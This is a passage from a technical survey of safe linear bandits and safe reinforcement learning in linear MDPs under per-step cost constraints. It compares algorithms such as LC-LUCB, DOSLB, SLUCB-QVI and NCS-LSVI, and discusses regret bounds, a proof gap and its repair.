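The averaged limit is reasonable in the Frozen Lake simulation of Amani and colleagues, because the costs there are probabilities of danger. They ran RSLUCB-QVI for 10 episodes of up to 1,000 steps on a 10-by-10 grid and averaged the results over 20 agents. Its success rate and return were comparable to those of CISR, which uses 10,000-step episodes and a teacher that intervenes to keep the learner away from danger. Amani and colleagues report success rates and returns but not the costs of individual draws, so the results are better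 evidence that the algorithm learns quickly than that it respects the limit.

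## The single-step case: safe linear bandits

When H = 1, each episode is a single action and the problem becomes a safe linear bandit. In each of T rounds, the learner receives a set of feature vectors, picks one, x, and observes a noisy reward with mean ⟨x, θ⟩ and a noisy cost with mean ⟨x, γ⟩. The mean cost must not exceed τ. Without this constraint, the best algorithms have regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. Bandit researchers developed the projected cost regression and the enlarged bonus in this setting before Amani and colleagues used them in linear MDPs.

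Many bandit papers take the zero vector as the known safe action. The margin is then the whole threshold τ.

### Exploring first

An early algorithm, Safe-LUCB, comes from *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, which studies a slightly different problem. Each action has a loss ⟨x, θ⟩, which the learner tries to keep small, and a cost ⟨Bx, θ⟩, where the learner knows the matrix B. Loss and cost therefore depend on the same unknown vector, and the learner observes only the loss. The algorithm has two phases:

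1. For T′ rounds, play random actions from a set that is safe whatever θ is. If θ has length at most S, every action with ‖Bx‖ ≤ τ/S belongs to this set.
2. In each remaining round, certify actions with the confidence ellipsoid and take the certified action with the lowest plausible loss.

The second phase uses only the ordinary bonus, so optimism fails whenever the learner has not certified the best safe action. The first phase limits the effect of this failure by taking random actions in all directions. These make the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix grow in proportion to T′, so the uncertainty of every action falls to order 1/√T′.

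The regret then depends on the slack of the best safe action, which is τ minus that action's cost. The paper calls this slack the safety gap, but Pacchiano and colleagues use that term for the margin of the known safe action. If the slack is positive and known, the first phase can be just long enough to certify the best safe action. The number of rounds this takes is proportional to β²/slack² and grows only logarithmically with T. Afterwards the usual proof applies and the regret is of order √T.

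If the slack is zero or unknown, the learner may stop short of the best action in every round after the T′ exploration rounds, losing an amount of order 1/√T′ each time. Ignoring constants, the total loss is T′ + T/√T′. This is smallest when T′ is about T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for regret of order √T.

The favourable case, in which the best safe action has slack, is narrow. If the action set is convex, slack means that no unsafe action earns more. If one did, the learner could move slightly towards it from the best safe action and earn more while staying safe, which contradicts the choice of best safe action. The best safe action can have slack while the constraint excludes a better action only if the action set is not convex, as when it consists of separate actions.

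One of the paper's simulations compares learning with and without the first phase. The actions form a square in two dimensions, and the best one has a cost of about −2.26 against a threshold of 0.9. With 1,054 rounds of random exploration, the learner has certified this action as safe by the time the second phase begins, but without them it has still not done so after 50,000 rounds. This is probably partly because playing x gives information about θ in the direction of x, while the cost depends on θ in the direction of Bx, so moving towards a promising action need not reveal whether it is safe. When the learner observes costs directly, each step towards an action also tests that action's cost, and later algorithms do not use a separate exploration phase.

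### Staying close to a baseline

Conservative bandits have a related constraint on the reward, which must not fall far below that of a baseline strategy. In the usual version, the learner's total reward at every round must be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned by then. Suppose the baseline earns 0.6 per round and α = 0.1. A learner that follows the baseline for 100 rounds has earned 60. It can then go 11 rounds with no reward and still satisfy the constraint, because the required total after 111 rounds is 111 × 0.54 = 59.94.

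A stage-wise conservative bandit must earn at least 0.54 in every round, so none of those 11 is allowed. Khezeli and Bitar's problem has the same kind of constraint, but with a fixed allowance instead of the fraction.

The stage-wise version is a per-step constraint in which the cost is the negative of the reward. It is easier than the general problem because the best action earns at least as much as the baseline, so it always satisfies the constraint with slack (at least 0.06 in the example). As in the favourable case of Safe-LUCB, the learner is therefore sure to certify the best action as safe once its uncertainty is small enough. This is not guaranteed when the cost is separate from the reward, since the most rewarding actions may also be the most dangerous.

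### What a good safe action is worth

Pacchiano and colleagues removed both the exploration phase and the dependence on slack. Their earlier *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* covered the averaged limit, and the 2024 paper added an algorithm for the per-step constraint, LC-LUCB. It maximises the reward estimate plus an enlarged bonus over the certified actions. If the known safe action has reward r₀ and cost c₀, then with high probability LC-LUCB never violates the constraint and its regret is of order

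(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof enlarges the bonus by the factor κ = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) and then applies the elliptical potential lemma as in the unconstrained case.

The ratio in the bound converts uncertainty about cost into lost reward, because the learner gives up reward whenever that uncertainty keeps it close to the safe action.

| Margin | Factor if r₀ = 0 | Factor if r₀ = 0.9 |
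|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 3 |

A company whose current strategy already works well can therefore tolerate a small margin. (The theorem of Pacchiano and colleagues implies that a smaller ratio makes learning easier, although they write at one point that it makes learning harder.) With several constraints, the bound has the same form and uses the smallest margin.

They also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least

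max{ d√T/(8e²), (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²) }

on some problem, provided that T is large enough. The second term reflects the slow start that a small margin causes. The learner needs on the order of 1/margin² observations of its first short blends to learn an unknown action's cost, and each can cost up to 1 − r₀ in reward. If the margin is as small as a constant over √T, this initial period takes up a fixed share of the run and the regret grows linearly with T.

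The upper and lower bounds do not match. A small margin adds an amount that does not grow with T to the lower bound, but it increases the factor multiplying √T in the upper bound. For a fixed margin and a very long run, these results do not show whether the constraint must cause more than a one-time loss. Pacchiano and colleagues also leave open whether the square in the second term is the best possible.

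For the averaged limit, the paper treats K separate actions without shared features. In each round, the learner solves a small linear programme, which always has a solution that mixes at most two actions. The regret is of order √(KT) times the same factor as before.

### Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, the learner adds random noise to its estimate and acts as if the noisy estimate were true, so it needs no bonus. Safe-LTS, an algorithm by Moradipari and colleagues, does this with the reward estimate and still uses the cost ellipsoid to certify actions. According to Pacchiano and colleagues, it works with a fixed convex action set and takes the zero vector as the safe action. Its regret is of order √(d³T)/τ, where d is the dimension, which is a factor of √d worse than LC-LUCB's. The analysis of Thompson sampling for unconstrained linear bandits has the same extra factor.

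In return, the computation is easier, because the learner maximises a linear function instead of one with a convex bonus. Pacchiano and colleagues still doubt that this is tractable for every convex action set, and note that the experiments with Safe-LTS needed approximations. Gangrade and Saligrama treat it as a single convex problem per round, which is right whenever the action set has a manageable description.

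Pacchiano and colleagues compared LC-LUCB with Safe-LTS in ten dimensions, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. LC-LUCB had lower regret at every threshold, and both algorithms had higher regret at lower thresholds.

### Choosing directions instead of actions

ROFUL, an algorithm by Hutchinson and colleagues, also allows no violations. It picks an optimistic action and then moves back towards the safe one, and its regret is of order d√T/τ. A fixed enlarged bonus must account for the largest reward parameter the learner considers possible, whereas ROFUL's bound depends on the true parameter. ROFUL's bound is therefore tighter when the assumed limit on the reward parameter is loose and the threshold is not very restrictive. In simulations, ROFUL had lower average regret than a fixed-bonus algorithm for thresholds between 0.25 and 1. For thresholds between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar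 and ROFUL's results varied more.

Working with directions also gives better rates in two special cases. In the first, the best safe action has a reward at least Δ higher than any safe action in another direction. ROFUL then picks a wrong direction in at most about d²/(τΔ)² rounds, up to logarithmic factors. A learner that knows Δ can first identify the best direction and then solve the one-dimensional problem of how far to go along it. For a fixed threshold, its regret is of order d²/Δ + √T. With d = 10, Δ = 0.5 and a million rounds, this is 1,200, ignoring constants, compared with 10,000 for d√T.

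In the second case, the action set consists of k line segments that start at the safe action. A confidence interval for one point on a segment can be scaled to apply to the whole segment, so the learner needs only k intervals instead of an ellipsoid that covers all of space. Hutchinson and colleagues use this in Safe-PE, an algorithm that works in phases of doubling length and drops directions with low estimated reward. Its regret is of order √(dT)/τ², an improvement by a factor of √d when k is much smaller than 2^d. However, the bound gets worse faster as τ shrinks, and ROFUL, despite its weaker guarantee, did better than Safe-PE in a ten-dimensional simulation.

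### Why √T remains

Even after finding the right direction, the learner in the first special case has regret of order √T. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) shows that this rate is unavoidable when the boundary of the safe set is unknown.

The proof uses a one-dimensional problem. The learner picks a number x between 0 and 1 and earns x. The cost is ax, the threshold is 0.25, and a is one of two numbers close to 0.5. For example, suppose T = 10,000, the noise has standard deviation 1, and a is either 0.495 or 0.505. The best action is then about 0.505 or 0.495, respectively. At x = 0.5, the mean cost is 0.0025 below the threshold in the first case and 0.0025 above it in the second, a difference of 0.005. The average of all 10,000 observations has a standard error of 0.01, so the learner cannot reliably tell the cases apart before the run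 ends.

A learner that allows no violations must stay at or below 0.495. If a is 0.495, it loses about 0.01 in reward per round, or 100 in total, which is √T. A learner that settles on 0.5 either loses about 50 in reward or exceeds the threshold by a total of 25, depending on a. If the two possible values of a are moved closer together as T grows, the larger of regret and hard violation still grows like √T.

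This problem would be easy if the learner knew the constraint. With a known polytope of allowed actions, an optimistic learner only has to choose among finitely many corners, and its regret can grow as slowly as log²T when one corner is clearly best. When the constraint is unknown, the learner may know which corner is best but not exactly where it lies. Here, the other two natural candidates, x = 0 and x = 1, are clearly bad, since the first earns about 0.5 less than the best action and the second exceeds the threshold by about 0.25.

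### Allowing small violations

An algorithm that forbids violations incurs this √T entirely as lost reward. DOSLB, an algorithm by Chen and colleagues, incurs it as constraint violation instead. It is optimistic about cost as well as reward. It takes the action with the highest plausible reward among those that are safe for at least one plausible cost parameter. It does not need a known safe action or a margin.

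Under a mild condition on the geometry of the optimum, DOSLB has regret of order d²log²T/Ξ and hard violation of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. The gap Ξ measures how easily every wrong combination of binding constraints can be detected through either low reward or high cost. The proof shows that DOSLB soon identifies which constraints bind at the best action. It then mostly plays actions that slightly violate those constraints and have at least as much reward as the best safe action.

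If excesses up to some ε do not count, the remaining violation grows only as log²T. Chen and colleagues argue that such a tolerance is often realistic. In a drug trial, for example, the limit on side effects is imprecise, and a slightly larger effect makes almost no difference to the patient. They add that the constraint limits only the mean anyway.

This argument is reasonable for the small excesses late in the run but weaker for the first rounds. Before there are any data, almost every action is plausibly safe, and DOSLB picks those whose reward could be highest. The first patients in the trial could therefore receive some of the most aggressive doses. A designer could protect a firm limit τ by giving the algorithm the threshold τ − ε, which would keep the total excess over τ to about log²T/ε. But the algorithm would then look for the best action under the lower threshold and, where the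 constraint binds, lose reward in proportion to ε in every round.

Chen and colleagues compared DOSLB with Safe-LTS in a simulation of 10,000 rounds, averaged over 30 runs. The actions are points in a triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), the reward is x₁ + 2x₂, and the cost is x₂, with a threshold of 0.5. The best safe action is (1, 0.5), with a reward of 2, and Safe-LTS receives (0,0) as its known safe action. The totals in the table add up both positive and negative differences, so a negative total means that the learner, on average, earned more than the best safe action or stayed below the threshold.

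| | Total reward lost | Total cost minus threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-LTS | over 7,000 | about −3,000 |
| DOSLB | negative | about 800 |

These totals imply that Safe-LTS's average action was roughly (0.9, 0.2), so the algorithm was still far from the boundary when the run ended. Its average reward was about 1.3 per round, out of a possible 2. DOSLB's average cost was about 0.58, or 16% above the threshold. The comparison illustrates how much reward a cautious algorithm can lose in a run of this length, but it includes only one such algorithm, and LC-LUCB did better than Safe-LTS in the experiments of Pacchiano and colleagues.

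### Adding noise to the constraint

DOSLB's main weakness is computation. Its exact version is NP-hard, and the approximation that Chen and colleagues use solves (2d)^(U+1) convex problems per round, where d is the dimension and U is the number of unknown constraints. With ten dimensions and three unknown constraints, that is 160,000 problems per round. Gangrade and Saligrama reduce this to a manageable number by using Thompson sampling for both reward and cost.

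Gangrade and Saligrama's main idea is to draw a single random vector, add it to the reward estimate and subtract it from every cost estimate. The usual analysis works only if the noisy estimates fairly often make the truly best action look both safe and at least as rewarding as it is. With their noise, a single estimate moves far enough in the right direction with probability of about 0.28. If the noise were independent for the reward and each of five constraints, the guaranteed chance of all six estimates doing so would be 0.28⁶, or about 0.0005. When the shared vector makes the best action look rewarding enough, it also makes that action look safe under every constraint, so the chance stays at about 0.28 however many constraints there are.

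Gangrade and Saligrama build three algorithms on this idea. One of them, S-COLTS, prevents violations by moving the sampled action back towards a known safe one. It avoids cone constraints, which they report can easily make the optimisation ten times slower. Its regret bound has the same exchange rate as LC-LUCB's, but with √(d³T) in place of d√T.

The other two algorithms allow violations of order √(d³T) and need no known safe action. E-COLTS requires only that some action has a positive margin. It uses about √(d³T) rounds of forced exploration, up to logarithmic factors, to ensure that the noisy problem has a solution. The exchange rate in the leading term of its regret is that of the best action with a positive margin, which the learner never has to identify. This rate can be much better than that of an action the designer knows is safe. However, E-COLTS has a one-time loss of order 1/margin⁴,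 which can be large in practice.

R-COLTS does not require a margin. In each round it draws several noisy versions of the problem, solves them all and plays the solution with the highest value. With enough draws, at least one version is almost certainly optimistic. For δ = 0.01, the formula for the number of draws gives 84 in round 10,000. Both regret and violation are of order √(d³T), regardless of the margins. Unlike DOSLB, R-COLTS runs in polynomial time, but it lacks DOSLB's log²T regret and its violation bound is larger by a factor of √d.

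### The bounds side by side

In the table, m is the margin of the known safe action, and g is the most by which any safe action's reward can exceed that of the known safe action. When the known safe action is the zero vector, m equals τ. The bounds omit constants and, except in the regret bound for DOSLB, logarithmic factors. The rows for Safe-LUCB give only the dependence on T.

| Algorithm or result | Main requirements | Hard violation | Regret |
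|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB, known positive slack | Convex set around zero | 0 | √T |
| Safe-LUCB, otherwise | Convex set around zero | 0 | T^(2/3) |
| Safe-LTS | Fixed convex set, zero vector safe | 0 | √(d³T)/τ |
| LC-LUCB | Star-convex set, known safe action | 0 | (1 + g/m) d√T |
| ROFUL | Star-convex set, zero vector safe | 0 | d√T/τ |
| Safe-PE | Few segments from the zero vector | 0 | √(dT)/τ² |
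| S-COLTS | Convex set, known safe action | 0 | (1 + g/m)√(d³T) + gd²/m² |
| DOSLB | Polytope, mild condition at the optimum | d√T | d²log²T/Ξ |
| E-COLTS | Convex set, some action with a margin | √(d³T) | √(d³T) times the best exchange rate, plus a one-time loss |
| R-COLTS | Some safe action exists | √(d³T) | √(d³T) |
| Lower bound of Pacchiano and colleagues | Known safe action | 0 | max{d√T, g/m²} |
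| Lower bound of Chen and colleagues | Any algorithm | The larger of violation and regret is at least √T | See left |

All the algorithms with zero violation start from a safe action or a safe region, and their bounds get worse as the margin or threshold shrinks. DOSLB and R-COLTS avoid this dependence because their early actions may be unsafe.

### Beyond linear functions

Pacchiano and colleagues extend the averaged limit to nonlinear rewards and costs from known function classes. The confidence set then contains all functions in the class that fit the data well, and the eluder dimension replaces d. Roughly, an action is independent of earlier ones if two functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier actions and still differ noticeably on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, so it limits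 how often the learner's predictions can be noticeably wrong.

The regret is of order

√(T · D_r · log N_r) + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) · √(T · D_c · log N_c),

up to further logarithmic factors and terms that do not grow with √T, where D_r and D_c are the eluder dimensions of the reward and cost classes and N_r and N_c the numbers of functions in them. The exchange rate multiplies only the part that comes from the cost, because the algorithm has a separate bonus for uncertainty about cost.

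Pacchiano and colleagues point out that the same approach fails for the per-step constraint without strong assumptions about the actions. A nonlinear cost can stay low along most of the segment from the safe action to another, then rise sharply just before the end, so safe blends of the two may provide little information about the other action. The averaged limit avoids this problem because it lets the learner occasionally play the other action.

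### From one step to many

The cost side of these algorithms carries over to longer episodes almost unchanged. The learner observes a noisy cost after every action, whether or not another step follows, so it can run the same regression and the same safety test at each of the H steps. LC-LUCB also allows the action set to change from round to round, which a learner in an MDP needs because each new state brings new feature vectors. (Pacchiano and colleagues describe the work of Amani and colleagues in two incompatible ways, once as using their star-convexity condition and once as possible only under the averaged limit. The first description fits the deterministic algorithm and the second fits only RSLUCB-QVI.)

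The lower bounds for bandits also apply to linear MDPs, because adding one constant coordinate to every feature vector turns a bandit into a linear MDP with a single step and dimension d + 1.

Exploration is harder to transfer to MDPs. Safe-LUCB can try random directions in any round because the same actions are always available, whereas a learner in an MDP must first reach the states where an action is informative. Hutchinson and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether choosing directions brings similar gains in constrained MDPs.

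The single-step case differs most from the multi-step case in how the learner estimates reward, because a bandit has no value function to estimate. The learner regresses on observed rewards alone, so β is of order √d and the proof needs no covering numbers. With multiple steps, the proof does need covering numbers, as for LSVI-UCB, and they must also account for a certified action set that changes with the data.

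## Many steps: the algorithm, the error in its first proof and the repair

Amani and colleagues' algorithm for episodes of several steps is SLUCB-QVI (Safe Linear Upper Confidence Bound Q/V Iteration). It is LSVI-UCB with a safety test before every maximisation and a bonus enlarged by the factor κ. Its regret proof had a gap, which Roknilamouki and colleagues found and closed four years later.

### SLUCB-QVI line by line

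The learner starts with the threshold τ, a safe action a₀(s) and its cost τ_h(s) for every state, and the numbers H, K, δ and λ. In episode k it does the following:

1. Observe the initial state, set Q_{H+1} = 0 and go backward through the steps h = H, …, 1.
2. At step h, use the costs observed at that step in earlier episodes to compute the estimated safe set A_h^k(s), by the projected regression.
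3. Fit the value parameter by least squares, w_h^k = Λ_h⁻¹ Σ_i φ_h^i · [r_h^i + V_{h+1}^k(s_{h+1}^i)], where V_{h+1}^k(s) is the maximum of Q_{h+1}^k(s,a) over the certified actions a in A_{h+1}^k(s).
4. Set Q_h^k(s,a) = min{⟨φ(s,a), w_h^k⟩ + κ_h(s)β‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ_h⁻¹}, H}, with κ_h(s) = 2H/(τ − τ_h(s)) + 1.
5. Go forward through the episode. In each state, take the certified action with the largest Q_h^k, and store the reward, the noisy cost and the next state.

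Line 3 recomputes the values for old data in every episode. A state that the learner visited in episode 10 has a new estimated safe set in episode 500, so the value used in the regression changes even if the Q-function at that state does not.

This revaluation also accounts for most of the computation. With 10,000 episodes of three steps, as in Amani and colleagues' simulation, the learner must find the best certified action about 100 million times.

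Write m for the smallest margin over all states and steps, and κ for 2H/m + 1. As before, β is the larger of the cost radius and c·dH√log(dT/δ) for some constant c. For δ below one half, Amani and colleagues' theorem states that with probability at least 1 − 2δ

Regret(K) ≤ 2H√(T log(dT/δ)) + (1 + κ)β√(2dHT log(1 + K/(dλ))).

The proof needs two events. The first is that the cost ellipsoids are valid, which makes every action safe. The second is that the value regressions are accurate, meaning that for all states, actions, steps and episodes

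|⟨φ(s,a), w_h^k⟩ − r_h(s,a) − P_hV_{h+1}^k(s,a)| ≤ β‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ_h⁻¹}.

Amani and colleagues state this relative to an arbitrary policy π, which is equivalent because Q_h^π − P_hV_{h+1}^π equals r_h for every policy. When both events hold, the enlarged bonus restores optimism. The rest of the proof follows the one for LSVI-UCB, except that each action's uncertainty is multiplied by (1 + κ)β instead of 2β, with β coming from the regression error and κβ from the bonus. The random fluctuations produce the first term of the bound, and the uncertainties produce the second.

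In their simulation, averaged over 20 runs, Amani and colleagues also tested a penalty as an alternative. They had LSVI-UCB maximise reward minus a multiple of cost, with multipliers of 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95. Larger multipliers reduced both violations and reward, while SLUCB-QVI had no violations. The theorem assumes rewards and costs between 0 and 1, but the simulation draws the reward and cost parameters from a normal distribution, so rewards and costs can be negative.

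### Where the proof fails

To show that the value regressions are accurate, Amani and colleagues cite a lemma of Jin and colleagues. The lemma relies on the covering argument for LSVI-UCB. In that argument, a finite list that covers the Q-functions also yields one that covers the value functions, because the set of actions is fixed.

SLUCB-QVI takes the maximum over the estimated safe set, which depends on the cost data. Suppose τ = 0.5 and a state has two actions, the known safe one with a Q-value of 0 and another with a Q-value of 1. If the highest plausible cost of the other action is 0.499, the state's value is 1. If slightly different observations raise that cost to 0.501, the value is 0. The Q-function is the same in both cases, so a list of Q-functions, however fine, cannot distinguish the two value functions.

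The error does not affect safety. True costs are fixed linear functions of the features, so the target of the cost regression does not change and no covering argument is needed. The error also does not affect the single-step algorithms or the last step of an episode, where the regression uses only rewards. But because of the error, the first proof did not establish that β is large enough for the value estimates at the earlier steps, and optimism and the regret bound depend on this. The proof for RSLUCB-QVI, the randomised version, uses the same lemma and has the same gap.

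### Objective–constraint decomposition

To close the gap, one needs a finite list that accounts for the safe sets as well as the Q-functions. Roknilamouki and colleagues construct it for a variant of SLUCB-QVI that has one cost regression on feature differences and a separate bonus for safety. Let x = φ(s,a) − φ₀, and suppose for simplicity that every state has the same margin m. (This m is the τ of Roknilamouki and colleagues.) Every value function of the algorithm then has the form

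V(s) = min{H, max over a of [⟨φ(s,a), w⟩ + ‖φ(s,a)‖_A + (2H/m)‖x‖_B]},

where the maximum is over the actions that satisfy ⟨x, γ̂⟩ + ‖x‖_B ≤ m. The matrices A and B are the inverse Gram matrices of the value and cost regressions, multiplied by the squares of their confidence radii. Two vectors and two matrices therefore determine V. For d = 5 that is 60 numbers, compared with 30 for LSVI-UCB.

The task is to show that V changes little when these numbers change little. Take two such functions, V₁ and V₂. Changing the objective and the constraint at the same time is hard to analyse, so Roknilamouki and colleagues insert a third function between them:

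| Function | Objective (w, A and B in the bonus) | Constraint (γ̂ and B in the safety test) |
|---|---|---|
| V₁ | first | first |
| V₃ | first | second |
| V₂ | second | second |

By the triangle inequality, |V₁ − V₂| ≤ |V₁ − V₃| + |V₃ − V₂|. They call this objective–constraint decomposition. (One sentence in the paper's proof outline swaps the roles of the two differences, and so does a slide in Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safe Constraints*. The detailed proofs have them right.)

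V₃ and V₂ maximise over the same set of actions, so the argument of Jin and colleagues applies. V₃ and V₂ differ by at most the largest difference between their objectives.

V₁ and V₃ have the same objective but different sets. Let Δ be the most by which the left-hand sides of the two safety tests can differ for any action. The comparison then has four steps:

1. Let a₁ be the action that attains the maximum in V₁. It passes the first test, so the left-hand side of the second test is at most m + Δ for a₁.
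2. Move from a₁ towards the safe action, keeping a fraction α of the difference x. Both terms in the test shrink by the factor α, so with α = m/(m + Δ) the result is at most m and the blend passes the second test.
3. By star-convexity, the learner has an action with the blended feature vector.
4. The objective at the blend falls short of its value at a₁ by at most (1 − α)C, where C is a bound on the size of the terms involved. Since 1 − α ≤ Δ/m, it follows that V₁ − V₃ ≤ CΔ/m.

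The same steps with the roles exchanged bound V₃ − V₁. In the example with two actions, step 3 is the one that fails. If the segment between the two actions is available and the safe action costs 0.2, a rise in the highest plausible cost from 0.499 to 0.501 forces the learner back to α = 0.3/0.301 ≈ 0.997, and the value falls from 1 to 0.997 instead of to 0.

Roknilamouki and colleagues set C = H + √‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm. This omits a term for the estimated value of the safe action, which least squares can make negative. Restoring the term adds at most 2H√(dK) to C when λ = 1. The larger C is harmless because it enters the final bound only through a logarithm.

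### The price of the correction

A change of Δ in the test reduces α more when the margin m is small, because m is the denominator of CΔ/m. With m = 0.3, a change of Δ = 0.001 leaves α at 0.997. With m = 0.003, the same change reduces α to 0.75, and Δ would have to be 0.00001 to keep α at 0.997. The list therefore needs a finer grid of cost parameters when the margin is small. The grid spacing is proportional to m for the entries of γ̂ and to m² for those of B, because B enters through a square root.

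The number of grid points is the product over all 2d + 2d² coordinates, so its logarithm has a term of order d² log(1/m). As in LSVI-UCB, this logarithm enters the confidence radius under a square root. The corrected radius for the value regression is

β₁ = c·dH√log(dK/(mδ)),

and Roknilamouki and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, the algorithm never violates the constraint and

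Regret(K) ≤ 2H√(KH log(dKH/δ)) + 2(β₁H + 3β₂H²/(mL))√(2dK log(1 + K/(dλ))),

where β₂ is the cost radius and L ≤ 1 is the limit on the length of feature vectors.

In the abstract by Roknilamouki and colleagues, a factor of √log(1/τ) multiplies the whole regret bound. Taken literally, this would make the regret zero at τ = 1. In the theorem, the margin appears inside a logarithm that is already large without it. For d = 5, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, with c held fixed, including the margin increases β₁ by 4% when m = 0.3 and by 17% when m = 0.003.

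The constant c can absorb the whole correction. If m is at least δ/(dK), then log(dK/(mδ)) is at most twice log(dK/δ), so multiplying c by √2 is enough. If m is smaller than that, the bound exceeds KH, the most reward a learner could lose, so it is trivially true. The bound in the 2021 paper was therefore essentially right, although its proof was wrong. This conclusion applies strictly to the variant with feature differences, but the same argument should work for SLUCB-QVI, because its projected safety test also depends only on one matrix and one vector of cost data.

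### Action sets with gaps

Without star-convexity, the blend in step 2 may not exist. Roknilamouki and colleagues give a one-dimensional example of how badly the covering argument can then fail. The states are the numbers 1 to n, the allowed actions are the points in [0, 1/3] and [2/3, 1], and Q(s,a) = a in every state. The cost is γ·s·a, where γ is the unknown parameter. The lemma doesn't give a value for the threshold, but the proof works for 2/3.

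In state 10, if γ = 1/10, the action 2/3 has a cost of exactly 2/3, so it is allowed and the state's value is 2/3. If γ = 1/9, the same action has a cost of 0.74 and is not allowed. The learner has to choose an action on the other side of the gap, and the value is 1/3. In general, the n parameters 1, 1/2, …, 1/n give n value functions, and any two of them differ by at least 1/3 in some state. No function can be less than 1/6 away from two of them, so any list that covers the class to within less than 1/6 has at least n members.

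In this example the feature s·a grows with the number of states, which violates the usual normalisation. But the conclusion still holds if we replace the state numbers with n different multipliers between 1/2 and 1 and set the threshold to 1/3. All the critical values of γ then lie between 1/2 and 1.

A list of n functions is not a problem in itself, because only the logarithm of n matters. For a million states, the logarithm is about 14. The argument fails when the state space is continuous, because no finite list is long enough. However, the example shows only that this method of proof fails, and a learner might still do well.

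### The Local Point Assumption

To deal with gaps, Roknilamouki and colleagues replace star-convexity by what they call the Local Point Assumption. Measure costs relative to the safe action, so that it has cost 0 and the threshold is m. The assumption has two parts:

- **Near the safe action:** every point of the feature hyperplane within a distance ε of φ₀ is the feature vector of some action, where ε is less than m/√d.
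- **Near the threshold:** if an action's cost c lies between m − ι and m, the learner can also take every blend of it with the safe action whose cost is between m − ι and c.

The action set may have any shape between these two regions, so the assumption keeps only the two parts of the segment that matter most for learning.

It is not simply weaker than star-convexity, because a finite union of line segments that meet at φ₀ is star-convex but, in more than two dimensions, contains no full neighbourhood of φ₀.

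The condition near the threshold is restrictive because it applies to every state. The action at the far edge of a gap, such as 2/3 in the one-dimensional example, must not have a cost between m − ι and m in any state, since the blends just below it are missing. If its cost varies continuously from state to state, and is well below the threshold in some states and above it in others, it must fall within this range somewhere. The assumption therefore excludes the example that motivated it. It fits environments in which the far side of a gap is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

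### The two phases of NCS-LSVI

The algorithm for such sets is Non-Convex Safe Least Squares Value Iteration (NCS-LSVI). For the first K′ episodes, the learner takes random actions whose feature vectors are at distance exactly ε from φ₀. The learner needs no data to know that these actions are safe. The cost parameter has length at most √d, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the cost of such an action exceeds that of the safe one by at most ε√d, which is less than m. After these episodes, the learner runs the variant of SLUCB-QVI described above.

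The random actions are small steps in all directions. Because costs are linear, they also provide information about distant actions, including those beyond a gap. The first phase lasts until β₂ times the uncertainty of every action is at most ι/4. After that, the highest plausible cost of an action exceeds its true cost by at most ι/2, so the learner has certified every action whose true cost is at most m − ι/2.

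This repairs the decomposition. Suppose the safety test changes by at most ι/2. An action with a true cost of at most m − ι passes the test before and after the change, so it needs no blend. Any other certified action has a cost within ι of the threshold, where the assumption guarantees that the blends needed for step 2 exist.

The exploration phase of Safe-LUCB serves to certify the best action. Roknilamouki and colleagues write that their first phase serves to control the covering number, but their proof of optimism also uses it to certify the best safe action when that action's cost is at most m − ι/2. Otherwise, the learner can use a blend. A single-step learner would still need some way to handle the gap, even though covering numbers play no role there.

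### How long the first phase lasts

According to the theorem, K′ must be at least the larger of

(8d/ε²) log(dH/δ) and (2d/ε²)(16β₂²/ι² − λ).

A random step of length ε adds about ε²/d to the Gram matrix in each direction, which gives the factor d/ε². (One definition in the appendix mistakenly uses the reciprocal.) Reducing the remaining uncertainty to ι/4 gives the factor 16β₂²/ι².

With d = 5, H = 3, δ = 0.01, ε = 0.05, ι = 0.1, β₂ = 3 and λ = 1, the first expression is about 117,000 episodes and the second is 4,000 × 14,399, or about 58 million. The formula assumes that feature differences have length at most 1, but two feature vectors of length 1 can be up to 2 apart. Allowing for that would make the phase about four times as long.

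More favourable action sets can shorten the first phase only to a limit, because ε must be below m/√d and ι below m. With a margin m of 0.3 and both parameters at these limits, the phase still takes about 890,000 episodes. This minimum length grows like 1/m⁴ as m shrinks.

The regulariser accounts for much of the 58 million episodes. The theorem sets λ = 1, so β₂ is at least √d and the first phase takes at least 32 million episodes, even if the costs have no noise. If the noise instead had a standard deviation of 0.01 and the cost regression had its own regulariser of 0.01, β₂ would be about 1/3 and roughly 700,000 episodes would be enough.

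During the first phase, the learner may lose up to H in reward per episode. The regret bound is therefore K′H plus terms of order √(K − K′), and it is uninformative for runs shorter than K′ episodes. The largest of the √(K − K′) terms has one factor of H too many in the main text, but not in the appendix, where it is derived. In their slides, Roknilamouki and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on 1/(ε²ι²) is fundamental.

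### The driving simulation

Roknilamouki and colleagues test NCS-LSVI on their example of the car that must either wait at an intersection or merge ahead of another car. The first car earns reward for the distance it covers in three steps. Its inputs change its speed along and across the road with unknown strengths, both set to 0.5 in the simulation.

Two mechanisms keep the car safe. In the first step, a collision-avoidance module, trained beforehand, blocks every action that would bring the absolute value of the sum of the two speed components to between 1/16 and 1/4. This creates the gap between waiting and accelerating. The learner only has to learn to stay in its lane, which extends from −0.3 to 1/3 across the road. Its known safe policy is to move at a speed of 0.001.

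They ran the algorithm with first phases of one, 300 and 2,000 episodes. The car never left its lane in any run, and with the 2,000-episode first phase, regret grew more slowly than the total number of episodes. In a second experiment they removed the other car and the module, which makes the action set star-convex, and skipped the first phase. Regret was again sublinear and the car stayed in its lane, consistent with the theorem for star-convex sets.

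The appendix gives reasons for caution:

- It states a total of 1,000 episodes, but one of the first phases lasts 2,000. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, since a run that consisted only of random exploration would have linear regret.
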